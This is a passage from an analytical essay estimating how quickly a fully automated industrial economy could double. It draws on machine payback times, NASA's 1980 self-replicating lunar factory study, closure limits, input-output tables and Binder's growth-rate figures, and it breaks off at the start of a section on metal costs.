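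Shubov also lists the weights and speeds of some metal 3D printers, so we can work out how long each would take to print its own weight in solid steel without stopping. *LMF Parts Fabrication Sector*, an appendix to the NASA study, describes a proposed glass-fibre plant for the Moon that would weigh 111 tons and make 9,100 tons a year.

| Machine or plant | Product | Time to make its own weight |
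|---|---|---|
| 25-ton pipe machine | Steel pipe | 2 days |
| Plate-rolling machine | Steel plate | 2 days |
| Proposed lunar glass-fibre plant | Glass fibre | 4 to 5 days |
| Nut-making machines | Nuts | 10 to 26 days |
| 97 kg metal printer | Almost any steel part | about 1 month |
| 1,100 kg metal printer | Almost any steel part | 7 weeks to 4 months |
| 600 kg metal printer | Almost any steel part | 21 months to 9 years |
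| Gigafactory Shanghai | Cars | about 5 months |

The fastest machines make a single simple product from material that is already pure. The printers can make many different parts, but they are much slower. A self-copying system built from a few flexible machines would have far fewer kinds of machine to copy than one built from specialised machines, but its machines would work more slowly.

Shubov's figure of 12 to 20 days is much shorter than the Shanghai one partly because it counts machines but not buildings. Since it also leaves out mining, smelting and power, it is good evidence only that shaping metal need not prevent a fast doubling.

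### The value of a factory and what it adds

Davidson and Hadshar compare values instead of weights, an approach that Binder and Constantin Arnscheidt suggested to them. They reason that if a $1 billion factory adds $1 billion of value a year, the stock of physical capital could double in a year, and if it adds half a billion, in two years. They use US Bureau of Economic Analysis figures for 2022, when American manufacturing produced $2.6 trillion of value with $5.4 trillion of physical capital, which gives a doubling time of 2.1 years. They print both amounts in billions, but these must be trillions, since the chipmaker TSMC alone has plant worth about $100 billion. The mistake does not affect the ratio.

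With continuous reinvestment and no lag, a payback time of 2.1 years gives a doubling time of 17 months. Manufacturing capital grows far more slowly today. Davidson and Hadshar explain that only a small part of it is used to make more capital, and that factories need human operators, whose numbers do not double every two years.

Value added is a business's sales minus what it pays other businesses for materials, parts, energy and services. The remainder covers wages, profits, taxes and the replacement of worn-out equipment. Measuring output by value added avoids the main fault of the weight estimate, because when a car maker buys American steel, the steel counts as the steelworks' output and the furnaces that made it count as part of the capital.

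However, mines, power stations, railways and construction companies are not part of manufacturing, so the ratio leaves out their output and equipment. It also leaves out the foreign factories that make imported parts. Manufacturers can pay all these suppliers out of their value added, which works as long as the suppliers have spare capacity. If manufacturing doubled every year or two, the suppliers would soon have to double as well. Binder's estimate includes them.

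The ratio also includes value added by factories that cannot make capital goods such as presses and furnaces. Food and medicine factories are examples. During a boom, their owners could use their revenue to buy presses, but somebody would still have to make the presses. Some of the value added also comes from patents and brands, which help a company charge more without speeding up its machines.

Some of the value added has to go toward replacing worn-out equipment. If 7 percent of the capital wore out each year, the doubling time would rise from 17 to 20 months. The figure for capital may also be too low, because statistics usually value an old machine at what it is worth now, while a copy of the factory would need a new one at full price.

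Davidson and Hadshar discuss three other corrections. The first is construction time, which they consider a small factor because companies in a hurry have built very ambitious factories in less than a year.

The second is the cost of labour, which they put at very roughly half the cost of producing physical capital. If half of the value added had to pay for labour, only 1.3 of the 2.6 would be left for new capital, and the payback time would double to about four years. They expect robots to cost less than people, and think that running factories day and night would more than offset the remaining labour cost. To offset the full labour cost, each factory would have to double its output. A factory that now runs a single shift could probably do that. But a robot economy would also need a great many steelworks and chip plants, which already run through the night and so have much less to gain.

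The third correction instead shortens the doubling time. Davidson and Hadshar expect AI to raise productivity enough to cut it by a factor of two to four, from 2.1 years to 6 to 12 months, which is how they arrive at "roughly 1 year or less". Combining the twofold gain from better workers with a threefold gain from better-run firms would give a factor of six, but they consider that too aggressive because new factories are hard to build quickly.

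These gains come from comparing workers and firms, but the doubling time depends on how much each machine produces. A better worker gets more out of a press only if the worker, not the press, limits output. Good management can keep machines running for more of the day, prevent breakdowns and reduce waste. Those gains could be large in a badly run factory, but a furnace already running at full power has little to gain. A factor of two therefore seems plausible for many factories, but a factor of four would probably require better machines as well as better management.

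### Closure

A factory that buys most of its parts can make its own weight in products very quickly, but it cannot copy itself. Closure is the degree to which a self-copying system supplies its own parts, materials and energy. The NASA study also applies the idea to information and assembly methods, since a factory that needs people to send it instructions or assemble its machines still depends on outsiders.

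Von Neumann's early model of a self-copying machine had very little closure. He imagined a machine floating in a sea of spare parts. It would follow instructions on a tape, picking up one part after another, throwing back the wrong ones and joining the right ones together. It would then copy the tape as well. The NASA study notes that such a machine is supplied with fairly advanced parts. In a still easier case, a robot could "reproduce" just by putting a fuse into an otherwise complete robot, without being any closer to making a robot itself.

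The study lists steps towards full closure. The easiest is a system that can copy itself from finished parts and subassemblies. It is harder to start from processed materials, and harder still to start from raw materials. Later steps require a system that uses only what is available on the Moon, and then a small "seed" that unpacks itself there and grows into a complete factory. The Shanghai plant does not reach the first step, because it makes cars rather than copies of itself.

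### NASA's lunar factory

The 1980 study proposed landing a 100-ton seed factory on the Moon, where it would make everything it needed from lunar soil and sunlight. It was meant to copy itself in one year.

*LMF Parts Fabrication Sector* calculates how fast the machines would have to run to meet the one-year target. If an average part weighs 0.1 kg, a 100-ton factory has about a million parts. For most of them, a casting robot would shape plaster moulds and other machines would fill the moulds with molten aluminium. If each batch held 100 parts, the robot would have to finish a batch every 52 minutes, or a part about every 30 seconds. According to the appendix, this is feasible because most parts are simple and the robot could use ready-made patterns.

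Casting would therefore not be what limits the factory to one copy a year. The calculation assumes a single robot with one square metre of working space, and a second robot would halve the time. According to the appendix, existing equipment could also coat surfaces with aluminium almost nine times as fast as making the factory's solar cells would require.

Whether the factory could make every part is much less certain. About 300 manufacturing techniques are in widespread use, and the study's team thought that four of them might be enough: plaster casting, coating with metal vapour, extrusion and laser cutting. To prove it, they would have had to list every part in the factory and show that machines using these techniques could make each one in the right quantity. In the appendix, they estimated that this would take tens of thousands of hours of work even for a simple system. They argued instead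 that the four techniques could make the kinds of parts found in ordinary machines, such as bolts, gaskets, springs and pipes. They left electronics to a separate design, for which they allowed seven tons of equipment.

The one-year copying time was a goal, and the calculations show that one important step could be fast enough to meet it. They don't show that the factory would have full closure, or that all its steps together would take only a year. The same study describes a workshop's idea for a self-copying factory in the asteroid belt, with an assumed copying time of five years.

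The NASA study also uses a formula that makes its factories multiply faster than a one-year copying time might suggest. If one copy takes t years, the formula gives e^(T/t) factories after T years. When t is one year, the number doubles every 8.3 months because the growth compounds continuously. If a copy does nothing until it is complete, the number doubles only once a year. In one of the study's examples, a seed on Mars multiplies for 36 years. One doubling a year would give 69 billion factories, while the formula gives 4.3 quadrillion, about 60,000 times as many.

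### Designs that import some of their parts

Later designs mostly accept less closure. *Space Development and Space Science Together, an Historic Opportunity* (2016) discusses a lunar factory with 80 percent closure, which would need a fifth of each copy's mass from Earth. Full closure would require more kinds of manufacturing, which would make the factory heavier. It would then take longer to copy itself unless its output rose in proportion to its mass.

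To reduce the weight problem, *Affordable, Rapid Bootstrapping of the Space Industry and Solar System Civilization* (2016) proposes starting with a simple set of machines that cannot yet copy themselves, and developing lunar industry from there towards full self-copying. This could save a lot of launch mass, but early growth would still depend on shipments from Earth.

Shubov's factory would work similarly, making metals, plastics, fuel, structures and simple machines on the Moon, Mercury, Mars or an asteroid, but getting its most complicated machinery from Earth. People would run it remotely from Earth or on site, and the number of astronauts it needed would nearly double each time the factory doubled. Shubov expects that total shipments from Earth may be larger during exponential growth than during the ten or so years of setting up the colony.

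Shubov does not calculate a doubling time for this factory. He says a factory that doubled in less than a year could grow into a large colony within two decades, while one that took many years would be of little use. The 12 to 20 days for shaping metal cover only one of the factory's four main systems, so they can't be used as its doubling time. The other three systems are power generation, the production of materials and transport.

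Borgue and Hein (2020), in *Near-Term Self-replicating Probes*, designed a much smaller machine, a space probe that would copy about 70 percent of its own mass. It would scoop up material from asteroids, print metal parts and assemble them with a robotic arm. It would make its own structures, antennas and mechanical parts, but it would bring chips, sensors, solar cells, lasers and wiring from Earth and could make no more copies once these ran out. They expected that such a probe could be ready within ten years, but they give no copying time.

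The percentage of its own mass that a probe can copy can overstate how much cargo it saves. Borgue and Hein's probe weighs 70 kg, of which it copies 47 kg and imports 23 kg. An ordinary probe with no equipment for copying itself would weigh only 25 kg. So nearly everything the self-copying probe makes is equipment for making more probes, and each copy saves just 2 kg of cargo from Earth. Borgue and Hein find that the design would reduce launch costs only after about 17 copies. It would break even after 7 copies if it could copy 75 percent of its mass, and after 4 if it could copy 90 percent.

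In Centauri Dreams' *A Metallurgist’s Doubts About Self-Replicating Probes* (2026), a metallurgist doubts that designs like these have dealt with the hardest problem. He asks whether anyone has worked out every step needed to turn asteroid rock into finished iron machine parts without supplies from Earth. He also asks how much closure is realistic without "vitamins", the small but essential parts that a self-copying machine has to import. Making them on site, he suggests, might leave the seed too heavy to launch. A follow-up, Centauri Dreams' *What the Comments Taught Me* (2026), identifies semiconductors as the hard part.

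These objections are stronger for a probe than for an industry on Earth. A probe has to be light enough to launch and may have to survive thousands of years in space. A robot economy on Earth could use large, specialised factories without having to fit them all into a small seed. It would also start with industries that already make every part, including the vitamins. But people still run those industries, and the robots would have to take over or copy all of them to reach full closure.

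### Why a small missing share matters

Suppose that a 100-ton factory copies itself in a year but has to import 1 percent of the mass of each copy, or one ton. If outside suppliers can deliver 1,000 tons a year, at most 1,000 new factories can start up each year. Starting from one factory, the number doubles every year for ten years before it reaches this limit. After that, it grows by 1,000 a year, so the next three doublings take one, two and four years.

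More closure delays the limit, but by less than one might expect:

| Share imported | Imports per copy | Most new factories in a year | Yearly doublings before the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | 20 tons | 50 | between 5 and 6 |
| 5 percent | 5 tons | 200 | between 7 and 8 |
| 1 percent | 1 ton | 1,000 | 10 |
| 0.1 percent | 0.1 tons | 10,000 | 13 |

The demand for imports doubles along with the factories, so halving the imported share allows just one more doubling. Cutting imports from 20 percent to 1 percent therefore allows only about four more.

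Outside supply can also grow. If it doubles every five years, factories that could otherwise double every year will eventually slow to that rate. The imported share affects when this slowdown begins, but not the growth rate afterwards. To grow faster in the long run, the system has to make the imported part itself, find a substitute, or keep reducing how much of it each copy needs.

A stockpile of imported parts only postpones the problem. If each new factory needed one ton of these parts, 10,000 tons would be enough for 10,000 factories. If the number of factories started at one and doubled every year, with no further deliveries, the stock would run out in a little over 13 years, and more than half of it would be used in the last year or so.

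The follow-up in Centauri Dreams describes a way to avoid the problem by giving up exponential growth. One commenter suggested a factory ship that would travel from star to star and build probes that could not copy themselves. The ship would not need full closure, but the number of probes would grow much more slowly.

At first, robot makers on Earth could draw on the whole human economy for outside supplies such as chips, bearings and electricity. A small robot industry might double many times before it needed more than existing companies could spare. Short doubling times during that period would not show that robots could keep up the same pace once they had to make everything themselves.

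## Capital goods: how fast a whole industrial economy can copy itself

A robot industry that outgrew its suppliers' spare capacity would need more chip plants and bearing factories, more of the machines that equip them, and more steel and electricity for all of them. These are capital goods, the things an economy uses to make other things, and a robot's payback time leaves most of them out.

Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion* models a fully automated economy in which robot manufacturing makes up only 1.4 percent of output, while construction and machinery make up 37 percent. So the doubling time depends on how fast all the machines and buildings in the supply chain can grow together.

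Government statistics contain most of the information needed to estimate how fast an industrial economy could copy itself. An input-output table records what each industry buys from the others, such as how much electricity and ore an aluminium smelter needs. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. According to Binder, Leontief used it in 1945 to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points. Military planners later used it to study how quickly industry could mobilise for a war with the Soviet Union. The steel forecast tested how well the tables predict what industries need from one another, but not how fast those industries can grow.

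The latest detailed American tables cover 2017. Companion tables list the equipment and buildings each industry owns, which also have to double for the economy to double.

### Where each industry's output goes

An economy uses up part of its output in production, such as the coal and electricity that go into making steel. Another part replaces worn-out machines and buildings. People consume some of the rest, and whatever remains can become new capital. To find the fastest possible growth, we assume for now that people consume nothing.

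Suppose first that the economy makes only one kind of good. Let a be the fraction of output that production uses up, b the amount of capital needed for one unit of yearly output, and d the fraction of the capital that wears out each year. If the economy grows at rate r, each unit of output has to supply r × b of new capital, so

1 = a + d × b + r × b, and therefore r = (1 − a)/b − d.

For example, if production uses up half of all output, each unit of yearly output needs one unit of capital, and a tenth of the capital wears out each year, then r is 0.4 and the economy doubles every 21 months. The calculation is the same as the payback formula r = 1/P − d, where the payback time P is b/(1 − a), which is two years in this example.

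A real economy makes many goods, and extra steel can't make up for a shortage of copper. Each good therefore needs its own equation. Written together, the equations are

x = Ax + Dx + rBx.

Here x is a list of the yearly output of every good. A is a table of the inputs that production uses up, such as the steel in each car. B is a table of the capital that each industry needs, such as the presses and buildings needed to make one car a year. D gives the part of that capital that wears out each year. D is a separate table because equipment typically loses 10 to 20 percent of its value a year, while buildings lose only 2 to 4 percent.

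The unknowns are the growth rate r and the proportions in which the economy makes the different goods. The Perron-Frobenius theorem guarantees one solution in which every good in the supply chain has a positive output. The r in that solution is the Von Neumann growth rate, the fastest steady rate at which an economy can grow if it reinvests all its output. With any other proportions, the economy would make too much of some goods and run short of others. The present American economy is far from the fastest-growing proportions, and shifting to them would take several years.

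### An economy with two goods

An invented economy with only robots and machines shows how much the machines matter. Machines here stand for all other capital goods, including factories and power plants. Each industry needs the following stocks:

| For a yearly output of | Robots needed | Machines needed |
|---|---|---|
| One unit of robots | 0.1 units | 2 units |
| One unit of machines | 0.1 units | 1.5 units |

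For simplicity, this example assumes that nothing wears out and production uses up no inputs. A tenth of a unit of robots makes a whole unit in a year. If we count only robots, they therefore seem able to produce their own equivalent in a tenth of a year, or about 5 weeks. With continuous reinvestment, they would double in less than 4 weeks.

But the robots also need machines to work with. Let R be the yearly output of robots and M the yearly output of machines. The economy needs a stock of 0.1R + 0.1M robots and 2R + 1.5M machines. If both stocks grow at rate r, then

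R = r × (0.1R + 0.1M) and M = r × (2R + 1.5M).

Dividing one equation by the other removes r and leaves an equation for the ratio of M to R. The solution is 15.3, so the economy has to make about fifteen units of machines for every unit of robots. Putting this ratio back into either equation gives r = 0.61, so the whole economy doubles in 13.6 months.

Halving the number of robots that each industry needs would cut the doubling time only to 13.0 months. Even if robots took no resources to make, it would fall only to 12.5 months, because machines would still have to make more machines. Halving the number of machines needed would cut the doubling time to 7.3 months.

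Wear and the goods used up in production lengthen the doubling time further. If a tenth of both stocks wore out each year, the economy would double in 16 months. If production also used up a fifth of each good's output, doubling would take 21 months.

### Why one industry's payback time is only an upper limit

Many of the fastest figures describe a single kind of machine or a single industry. To apply them to the whole economy, we also need to count what each industry requires indirectly. A new power station needs steel, the steelworks needs electricity to make that steel, and the power company needs steel to supply that electricity. Each round adds a smaller amount, and the total is finite in any economy that can grow.

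We can rearrange the balance equation as x = rKx, where K = (I − A − D)^(−1) B and I is the identity matrix. Each entry of K is the total output of one good needed, directly and indirectly, to build the capital that produces one unit of another good per year. Each diagonal entry is an industry's payback time, the time it needs to make enough of its own product to replace its capital.

*The AI Industrial Explosion* uses this table to show that every industry's payback time limits the growth of the whole economy. The argument is short. On a steady growth path, the output of good i has to cover r times what all industries need of it, including the industry that makes it. None of these needs is negative, so the output must at least cover r times what the industry needs for itself. If K_ii is its payback time,

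x_i ≥ r × K_ii × x_i, and therefore r ≤ 1/K_ii.

An industry's payback time sets an upper limit on growth, but a short payback time doesn't show that growth will be fast, because the industry also has to supply the rest of the economy. In the two-good economy, the robots' payback time of 0.1 years limits the growth rate to 10 a year, and the machines' payback time of 1.5 years limits it to 0.67 a year. The actual rate is 0.61 a year.

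In a large economy, even the lowest of these limits can be far above the true rate. Binder calculated the payback times of American industries with robots in place of workers, plants running as in a wartime emergency, and no equipment that exists only for people:

| Industry | Payback time | Highest growth rate it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Oil and gas extraction | 41 days | 9.0 a year |
| Electric power | 30 days | 12.3 a year |
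| Machine tools | 29 days | 12.6 a year |
| Iron and steel | 18 days | 20.1 a year |
| Computing | 10 days | 35.8 a year |

The economy's maximum growth rate is 1.15 a year, so it would take just over seven months to double, although judging by the limits above alone, it might double every four weeks.

The difference arises because each industry's own product is only a small part of its capital. Imagine ten industries that each need a dollar of capital per dollar of yearly output, and buy it in equal parts from all ten. Each industry needs only ten cents' worth of its own product per dollar of yearly output, so its payback time is a tenth of a year. But the economy as a whole needs a full year's output to copy its capital. If statisticians divided each industry into ten smaller ones, the payback times would fall to under four days, but the economy would grow no faster.

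A robot that pays for itself in six weeks, or a pipe machine that makes its own weight in two days, is therefore no evidence that an economy can double in weeks. Slow paybacks are better evidence of how fast an economy can grow. If the same American economy ran entirely on electricity from today's solar panels, the power industry's payback time would rise to 1.6 years. That alone would limit growth to 0.64 a year, fairly close to the 0.48 that Binder finds for the whole economy.

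### Growth rates for American industry

The main calculation in Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion* uses the 2017 tables for 398 American industries. Official figures for private capital omit roads, water systems and public power companies, so Binder adds them, raising the total from about $27 trillion to $34 trillion.

Robots and data centres replace all the workers. One $30,000 robot body works around the clock and replaces about four people. A server with its share of the data centre costs $425,000 and replaces about 130. Each worker is therefore replaced by about $7,500 of robot and $3,300 of computing equipment, compared with a yearly labour cost of about $70,000. Nobody makes such robots in large numbers yet, so Binder assumes that making them takes a mixture of the inputs used by the machinery, electronics, car and electrical equipment industries.

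The result depends on how hard the economy works its equipment. Binder considers four levels:

- Current use, with plants running as they do now.
- Full production, with no idle machines during existing shifts.
- Emergency use, with plants running day and night, as in wartime, but stopping for maintenance and tool changes.
- Round-the-clock use, with every plant running 168 hours a week and never stopping.

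The table gives growth rates per year at each level, and each row includes the effects of the rows above it:

| | Current | Full production | Emergency | Round the clock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 1.38 |
| Cost of robots and computing | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| Higher mining and energy costs | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| Construction and delivery lags | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.95 |

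The last row gives doubling times of 18 months at current use, about 14 months at emergency use and 9 months around the clock. Binder expects an automated economy to fall between the emergency and around-the-clock figures. Robots could do maintenance faster than people, but furnaces would still need to cool and cutting tools would wear out.

The round-the-clock figure is much less realistic than the emergency one. Construction crews now work about 40 hours a week, so running their equipment for all 168 hours would require more than four times as much work from the same cranes and excavators. Binder also assumes that equipment wears out at the same yearly rate however much it is used. If wear rose in proportion to output, the growth rate would be 0.09 lower with round-the-clock use, but only about 0.025 lower with emergency use.

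The result for current use is close to the 17 months that follow from Davidson and Hadshar's ratio of manufacturing capital to value added. The agreement is partly luck, because their figure leaves out suppliers, wear and lags, which would all lengthen it, but also assumes today's mix of factories, while Binder's economy stops making things that do not help it grow. In Binder's economy, machinery rises from 1.1 to 17.1 percent of output, primary metals from 0.6 to 6.7 percent and construction from 4.7 to 19.5 percent. Binder advises against taking these shares too literally because they use present prices.

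#### If robots and computing cost more

Robots and computing barely slow growth at the costs Binder expects. If both cost ten times as much, the growth rate at emergency plant use falls from 0.79 to 0.46 per year, before accounting for mining costs and lags. The doubling time rises from 10.5 to 18 months. At current plant use, it rises from 1.2 to 2.1 years.

Such an increase would cut the growth rate by about 40 percent, so Binder's claim that it would barely affect growth is too strong. But the cost of labour still matters far less than a payback calculation for a single robot would suggest. A robot that costs ten times as much takes ten times as long to pay for itself, while the economy's doubling time rises by only about 70 percent.

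Computing could cost more than ten times as much as Binder assumes. Binder relies on a 2020 estimate by the researcher Joseph Carlsmith of the computing power needed to match a human brain, and Carlsmith's plausible range spans a factor of 10,000. At a hundred times the central estimate, each replaced worker would require about $330,000 of computing equipment, or several years' wages. The economy would then grow much more slowly until AI became more efficient.

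#### Other countries

Binder repeated the free-labour calculation for 18 countries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies. The figures for Ireland and the United Kingdom are unreliable, in Ireland's case because multinational companies report profits there that they earn elsewhere. Results for the other countries range from 0.39 a year in Germany to 0.68 in France, or doubling times of 1.8 years and one year respectively. Their average is 0.54, the same as the American figure in this simplified version of the calculation.

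The fast result is therefore not specific to the United States. The comparison can't reveal errors that affect all countries equally, such as a general undervaluation of old equipment. It also excludes China, because Binder could not find reliable data.

### How much of the output people consume

The analysis so far assumes that the economy puts everything it makes into further growth. The people who own the machines would also want houses, holidays and medical care, and Binder estimates that Americans now consume about four-fifths of what they produce. But investment would become far more profitable once robots could run the new factories.

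*The AI Industrial Explosion* uses a standard economic model, the Ramsey model, to estimate how much people would reinvest. It weighs consumption now against greater consumption later, and gives an economy's best growth rate as

g = (r − ρ)/η.

Here r is the Von Neumann growth rate. The discount rate ρ measures how strongly people prefer consumption now to consumption a year from now, and it rises if they fear that a war or another catastrophe will deprive them of future consumption. The parameter η measures how quickly additional consumption loses value as people get richer. Most estimates of η lie between 1 and 2. When ρ is small, people reinvest about 1/η of net output.

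In Binder's illustration, with an η of 1.5 and a ρ of 0.1, growth at emergency use falls from 0.59 to 0.32 a year, which gives a doubling time of 2.2 years. Growth around the clock falls from 0.95 to 0.57 a year, which gives a doubling time of 1.2 years. With an η of 2 and the same ρ, the economy at emergency use would double in 2.8 years.

The formula describes a single planner who looks after everybody's interests, but real companies and governments compete. Suppose two countries start at the same size and could both grow at 0.8 a year. If one reinvests everything and the other only half, the first will produce more than twice as much as the second after two years. A government that feared its neighbour might therefore reinvest far more than its citizens would choose.

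Competition could greatly increase reinvestment, but it might not. Private investment in the United States is now about 18 percent of GDP, according to *The AI Industrial Explosion*. If an automated economy reinvested only 18 percent of its net output, it would take about six years to double at emergency use. How much the economy reinvests could therefore change the doubling time more than a tenfold rise in the cost of robots would.

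People might also run out of things they want. Binder estimates that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, so consumer demand could absorb at least three doublings. After that, growth would depend more on what governments and owners wanted to build, such as weapons or more computers.

### Dollars, averages and missing workers

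The tables can be used to estimate growth even though they record dollars and growth depends on physical quantities such as tons of steel and hours of machine time. If the price of steel doubled and nothing else changed, the tables would show twice as many dollars of steel in every car but half as much ore and electricity per dollar of steel. These changes cancel, so the calculated growth rate stays the same. High profit margins cancel in the same way, though they distort a ratio based on value added.

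The cancelling works only if a dollar buys the same thing for every customer. It also does not correct the low valuation of used equipment, which affects Binder's estimate as well as Davidson and Hadshar's. If the average machine were recorded at two-thirds of its price when new, the economy would need 50% more capital per unit of output than estimated, and would grow about a third more slowly. Nearly all machines in a fast-growing economy are young, so fewer would need replacing, which would offset some of this slowdown. The remaining slowdown could still add several months to the doubling time.

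Another possible error comes from averaging different businesses within an industry. Suppose an industry consists of toolmakers, who need three dollars of capital per dollar of output, and toymakers, who need one. If the two groups have equal output, the tables show an average of two. An economy that needs tools but no toys would then grow more slowly than calculated. If the toolmakers needed less capital than the toymakers, the economy would grow faster than calculated.

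Coarser tables have so far given lower growth rates. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder compares the 398-industry table with a simplified 71-industry version. In the simplified version, the rate at emergency use falls from 0.79 to 0.71, and the free-labour rate at current use falls from 0.61 to 0.57. This suggests that even finer tables might raise the estimate slightly.

However, the 398-industry version relies on statistics that give capital per dollar of output for only about 70 broad industries, so it assigns each smaller industry the average of its group. Chip plants, for instance, get the same figure as other makers of electronics. TSMC's plant is worth about 1.4 times its yearly revenue, and companies that only assemble devices probably need much less capital relative to revenue. The calculation may therefore underestimate the capital needed for chips, though chips are too small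 a part of the economy for this alone to change the result much.

#### Work that robots cannot do

The most important assumption is full automation, meaning that Binder's economy needs no people to make its capital goods. It doesn't need robots that can replace babysitters or lawyers. But if robots couldn't do a few of the tasks involved in making capital goods, the economy could grow only as large as the available workers could support.

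Binder replies that this limit could be far off, because people displaced by robots could do the remaining tasks. If people had to do one task in twenty, production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of workers. That is a little over four doublings, or about five years under emergency use. Binder expects that engineers would probably have automated the last tasks by then.

The reply works if most people can learn the missing tasks, but it is much weaker if those tasks need rare skills. For example, a shortage of technicians who can adjust chip-making equipment might stop growth after one or two doublings, even with millions of former factory workers looking for jobs.

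Economic history gives some support to both sides. The economists Jones and Tonetti calculate that if American businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, they would have lost 87 percent of their productivity growth through 2023. Most of the growth came from machines taking over more tasks. Improving the machines that do a fixed set of tasks brings limited gains, because the tasks left to people hold back total output. This is a good reason to expect slow growth while automation is incomplete, but it does not contradict Binder's estimate, which applies only after the last necessary task has been automated.

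Economic theory also suggests that automation would speed up growth even without new inventions. The economists Trammell and Korinek find that fully automating production, so that machines can replicate themselves, would greatly raise the growth rate. Automating research would make this rise happen faster but might not cause it alone.

The tables show how fast industry could copy itself if robots did all the work, but not how likely full automation is. Moorhouse (2026) interviewed Binder about the series in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, and a reader who shared the interview objected that Binder shows that an industrial explosion is possible but says very little about how likely it is. That is a fair description of the calculation, and estimating the probability of full automation requires other evidence.

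### Production methods that suit robots

In the main estimate, Binder keeps the production methods of 2017 and replaces only the workers. Those methods suit an economy in which labour is expensive and people have to be present. In the third part of the series, Binder examines how much faster industry could grow if it used existing methods that suited robots.

The most certain gain comes from cutting spending on things only human workers need. A mine without workers needs no lunches, payroll department or driver's cabs on its trucks. The largest saving is on offices. If construction in each industry takes the shortest time anyone has demonstrated, removing these costs raises growth from 0.68 to 0.88 a year and cuts the doubling time from about 12 months to 9.5.

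Binder considers three further changes less certain:

- Better management. The best tenth of plants in a typical manufacturing industry produce at least 50 percent more from the same inputs than the average plant. Binder assumes that AI could close about a third of the gap.
- Cheaper equipment that wears out sooner. In an economy that doubles every year, a machine built to last 30 years would see the economy grow a billionfold during its life. Almost all of its output would come when it no longer mattered.
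- More labour and less machinery. Robots and computing would cost about 8 percent of a worker's present wage, so companies could save on equipment by using more labour.

Together, these changes raise the growth rate to between 1.28 and 1.41 a year, a doubling time of about 6 months. The higher figure relies on the AI model Claude's estimates of how much cheaper each kind of equipment could be, and Binder notes that no measurements support them. The effect of cheap labour is also uncertain, because economists have studied how companies respond to small changes in wages, not to a fall of 92 percent.

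#### Older factories

Binder calculated the free-labour growth rate from American tables going back to 1947 and found that it has more than halved since then. Over those decades, companies replaced workers with machinery, which increased output per worker but also the capital needed for each unit of output.

As an illustration, Binder compares a 1947 steel mill that employs fifty people with a 2017 mill that employs five but needs far more machinery. At today's wages, the newer mill is cheaper to run. If robots made labour almost free, the older one would be the better choice for growing the economy quickly.

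Binder then used a computer program to choose the best production method for each good from the tables for 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 and 2017. The methods for robots and computers always came from the 2017 table, since the earlier economies couldn't make them. Only 97 of the 398 industries were similar enough across the years to compare. A modern accountant, for example, does very different work from one in 1947.

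For the goods that the program could compare in physical units, such as tons or kilowatt-hours, the older methods raised growth to 1.12 a year, or a doubling every 7.4 months. This figure includes the savings from removing what people need. With all 97 industries, better management and cheaper equipment, growth reached 1.69 to 1.84 a year, or a doubling every 4.5 to 5 months. Binder's central estimate is between 1 and 2 a year, or a doubling every four to eight months.

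The 7.4-month figure is the more reliable result, because a ton or a kilowatt-hour means much the same in every year. For many of the other goods, Binder had to compare inflation-adjusted sales, which can miss large changes in quality. The 1947 data also have gaps, so Binder assumed that each industry owned the same mix of equipment and buildings that year as in 1963.

All these faster rates still assume that people consume nothing, and Binder did not recalculate the effect of scarcer raw materials. The faster rates also depend more on cheap robots than the main estimate does. If robots and computing cost ten times as much as Binder expects, a mill designed for fifty workers would lose much of its advantage over one designed for five.

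## Raw materials and chips

The estimates so far mostly assume today's metal prices. The copper in a $30,000 robot is fairly cheap because mining companies already have working mines in ore rich enough to be profitable at those prices. If robots doubled every year, companies would have to open new mines in poorer ore, and each tonne of metal would take more trucks, crushers and electricity. A payback time based on today's prices leaves out this extra equipment and energy. Davidson and Hadshar also leave it out when they argue that robots would multiply at a constant rate if technology stood still, "ignoring resource constraints for simplicity".

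In a later exchange with a commenter, Davidson argued that new deposits and better technology have made up for scarcity in the past, and he saw no reason to expect worse in future. But innovators had decades to respond to past scarcity. An economy that doubled in a year would have to mine about as much copper in that year as people have mined in all of history.

### Copper and falling ore grades

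Poorer ore matters more for copper than for any other bulk metal. Mined ore averaged about 2 percent copper in 1900 and averages about 0.5 percent today, so companies have to process four times as much rock for each tonne of metal. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates how much further the copper content of ore would fall if the economy kept growing.

The world has mined about 800 million tonnes of copper. Binder says that nearly all of it is still in use in buildings, infrastructure and equipment, so doubling the capital stock would take roughly another 800 million tonnes. At today's rate of 23 million tonnes a year, that would take 35 years. Companies would mine the richer deposits first, so the ore grade would fall from 0.5 percent copper to about 0.37 percent by the end. They would then have to mine about 1.4 times as much rock for each tonne of copper, and would need about 1.4 times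 as much mining equipment per tonne.

Binder makes similar estimates for other metals. The table gives the mining capital needed per tonne, as a multiple of today's, for economies of different sizes:

| Metal | Economy twice as large | Five times | Ten times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iron | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Aluminium | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Copper | 1.4 | 2.0 | 3.3 |
| Nickel | 1.5 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| Dysprosium | 1.7 | 4.0 | 7.0 |

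The copper figures are rough. Binder gives no source for the claim that nearly all copper is still in use. If a third of it had ended up in landfill, doubling the stock in use would take about 530 million tonnes, and grades would fall more slowly. The effect of grade on cost is also uncertain. In a 2015 analysis of 34 metals by Fizaine and Court, which Binder cites, the energy needed per tonne of metal rose less than in proportion to the extra rock, because smelting takes the same energy whatever the ore's grade. By their formula, a fall from 0.5 to 0.15 percent copper would double the energy per tonne, whereas Binder's rule gives a factor of 3.3. For mining and milling alone, a 2016 study by Koppelaar and Koppelaar found a steeper rise, because companies have to grind poorer ore more finely.

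Dysprosium could matter more to robots than to industry as a whole. It is a rare earth metal that helps strong magnets work at high temperatures, and compact electric motors rely on such magnets. It always occurs mixed with other rare earths, so companies would have to mine and process 50 to 100 times the mass of dysprosium they wanted. Ferrite magnets contain no rare earths, but they are only about a tenth as strong by the usual measure, which is a serious drawback in a robot's wrist.

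### Why costlier metal barely slows growth

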